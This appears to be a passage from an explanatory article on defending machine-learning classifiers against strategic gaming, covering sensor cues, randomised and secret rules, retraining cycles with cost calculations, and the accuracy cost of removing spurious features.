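The operator can strengthen the evidence from the object itself instead of weakening a cue. In the linear model from the first section, a driver who parks in a suitable field escapes 91% of the time. If the operator adds a heat sensor with a noise variance of 0.1, the best weights become 1/15 for the visible truck, 4/15 for the road and 10/15 for heat. The same driver then escapes only about 4% of the time. The sensor's noise variance must be below a third for the typical truck in a field to score above zero. This is Alavi's condition that the truck's own features must outweigh the cues the adversary can move.

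A driver can defeat the heat sensor for free by letting his engine cool, so heat is another spurious cue for parked trucks. A weighing strip in the road is harder to defeat because a loaded truck has to be heavy. However, the strip costs money at every site, and a haulier can drive around it.

### Hiding the rule, randomising it and limiting attempts

An operator can also keep the rule secret, but it may not stay secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) simulated applicants who shared their application outcomes, with 5% of the reports wrong. On credit card fraud data, hiding a fixed rule worked well at first, but the advantage was gone within 100 shared outcomes.

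One proposal is to announce several rules and draw one at random for each decision. Suppose a bank has two rules, each of which relies on a different cue, and faking either cue costs an applicant 3. If the bank always uses the same rule and the loan is worth 5 to him, he fakes that cue and gains 2. If the bank tosses a coin to choose the rule, faking one cue gets him the loan half the time, which is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it costs. Faking both guarantees him the loan but costs 6, more than the loan is worth. He therefore fakes neither, even though he knows both rules. The coin toss deters him only when the loan is worth between 3 and 6. Below 3, he wouldn't fake a cue even under a fixed rule, and above 6 he gains by faking both.

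Geary and Gouk found this kind of middle range on three datasets. At the level of difficulty of gaming where randomising helped most, a random choice between two decision trees was 8, 13 and 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. Adding more trees helped little, and randomising made no difference when gaming was very easy or very hard. The applicants were simulated, and gaming was equally hard for all of them, to a degree the institution knew. Unlike secrecy, randomising kept its advantage after applicants had pooled their results, because past draws don't reveal the next one.

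A random decision rule can treat identical applicants differently. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), an institution may need random rules to reach the highest accuracy, but using them can cause legal problems. Applicants also have to trust that the rule is really random, which may require an outside audit.

Keeping a classifier secret can even hurt the institution that uses it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, so they may adapt to rules the institution has already dropped. In one result, this multiplies the bound on the institution's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weighting of past rules. At γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times as high. The bound describes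 the worst case, so secrecy might hurt a typical institution much less.

Limits on attempts slow an adversary who works alone but do little against a hundred applicants who each apply once and post the result on a forum. Together they collect a hundred outcomes, as many as it took to expose the hidden rule in the simulation. Sharing has a drawback for them, because the operator can read the forum too. Strict limits also hurt honest people, such as an applicant who mistyped his income and has to wait a year to correct it.

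### Retraining as new tricks appear

No list of cues is complete, so most operators will have to retrain at some point. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the defences they built at Facebook against spam and phishing. Their opponents had skilled staff and large networks of infected accounts. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* describes the engineers' four-phase model of the contest. During "attack", nobody has noticed the trick. During "detect", the defender has noticed it but hasn't yet organised a response. "Defense" begins when the response makes the trick useless, and "mutate" begins when the attacker realises this and starts to change his method. The attacker controls the first half of the cycle and the defender controls the rest.

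The defender wants to shorten the attacker's half of the cycle and lengthen his own. In slides about the same system, Stein (2011) lists the importance of fast responses as one difference from ordinary machine learning. His chart of a phishing attack covers about 20 hours. A physical trick such as a new paint scheme may last longer, because developers need pictures of it before they can respond.

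A simple calculation shows when retraining defeats the adversary. Suppose a new trick costs him A to develop, works for T days and gains him G a day. His profit is GT − A, so he has no reason to continue if

T < A/G.

If a group of hauliers spends €10,000 on a trick that saves €2,000 a day in charges, the operator has to make it useless within five days to stop them profiting. The deadline doesn't depend on the operator's retraining cost, R, because the hauliers care only about how long the trick lasts. R determines whether the operator can afford to keep countering such tricks.

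Suppose each retraining costs R = €20,000 and the hauliers always have another trick ready. The operator then loses G + R/T a day in unpaid charges and retraining costs.

| Days until the trick stops working | Hauliers' profit per trick | Operator's cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | Grows by €2,000 a day | €2,000 |
| 30 | €50,000 | €2,667 |
| 10 | €10,000 | €4,000 |
| 4 | −€2,000 | None, once the hauliers stop |

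Retraining every ten days leaves the operator worse off than doing nothing, because the operator pays for each new model and the hauliers switch tricks at once. Retraining in four days makes the tricks unprofitable. An operator who can't get below the five-day limit gains from retraining only if the hauliers need time to find the next trick. If they need M days, retraining saves GM in charges, so it is worthwhile when its cost, R, is less than GM. With these figures, M has to be more than ten days.

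The defender can win by detecting tricks sooner, raising A or lowering G. Training away the cheapest cues raises A, because the hauliers have to find or build something more expensive. Retraining against a whole family of tricks raises both A and M. Sharing a trick helps the adversary. If ten times as many hauliers use it, they save €20,000 a day for the same development cost, and the operator has only half a day to respond. But widely shared tricks are easier to notice, so a group that wants to avoid the operator's attention has to accept a smaller G.

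The condition also assumes that the adversary cares about money and expects a fast response. An army may accept a loss on every trick if one convoy gets through.

### The price in accuracy

A serious objection to removing cues is that they carry real information. In the first section's example, dropping the road multiplied the error variance by five. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even on balanced data, where each class appears equally often with each spurious feature. A large model can fit its training data in many ways, and removing a feature changes which fit training produces. The new fit may rely more on another spurious feature.

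The loss in average accuracy varies widely. Zheng, Ye and Zhang's *ShortcutProbe* looks for features that lead a model to put examples of different classes into the same class, then retrains only the model's last layer so that those features no longer help. The table compares the original and retrained models. The "worst group" is the combination of class and cue with the lowest accuracy. The last column gives the share of inputs that must come from adversaries before the retrained model makes fewer errors overall, assuming that adversaries always present inputs from the worst group and that honest users' inputs resemble the average.

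| Task | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group | Adversaries' share at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 93.3% → 95.0% | 80.3% → 90.8% | None needed |
| Relations between sentences | 82.2% → 82.6% | 67.0% → 74.3% | None needed |
| Hair colour in photographs | 95.2% → 91.4% | 45.6% → 83.4% | 9% |
| Toxic comments | 92.2% → 88.5% | 58.5% → 79.9% | 15% |
| Chest X-rays | 90.8% → 79.0% | 22.0% → 75.0% | 18% |

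Retraining did not lower accuracy in two of the five tasks. Part of the improvement may come from extra data, because the retrained models also learned from examples that the original ones hadn't seen. *Spurious Tool Use* also reports that rewarding a model for using tools only when necessary nearly eliminated the cue's effect without lowering accuracy.

Removing cues lowers accuracy most when the object's own features are hard to read. In one of Alavi's tests, a network used four artificial cues to tell small pictures of cats and dogs apart with 99.2% accuracy, while the animals alone allowed only about 73%. When all four cues were misleading, the original network got every picture wrong, and one trained without them got about 71% right. Removing the cues therefore improves overall accuracy only if adversaries send more than about 27% of the pictures.

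Those shares assume that all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an adversary's input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share for toxic comments falls from 15% to under 2%. So a forum might well accept the lower average accuracy, since commenters choose their words and can keep reusing whatever gets past the filter. For the X-rays, the worst group depends on the patient's race, sex and diagnosis, which nobody changes to mislead a model. A hospital may still want to remove the cue, because a model that is right 22% of the time for one group of patients is unfair to them, but the threat of an adversary adds little to that reason. In other cases, the operator can avoid losing accuracy by keeping a cue that is too hard for adversaries to change. If people respond to a decision rule by really improving, as in the theorem on causal rules, dropping the cue can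 even reduce errors.
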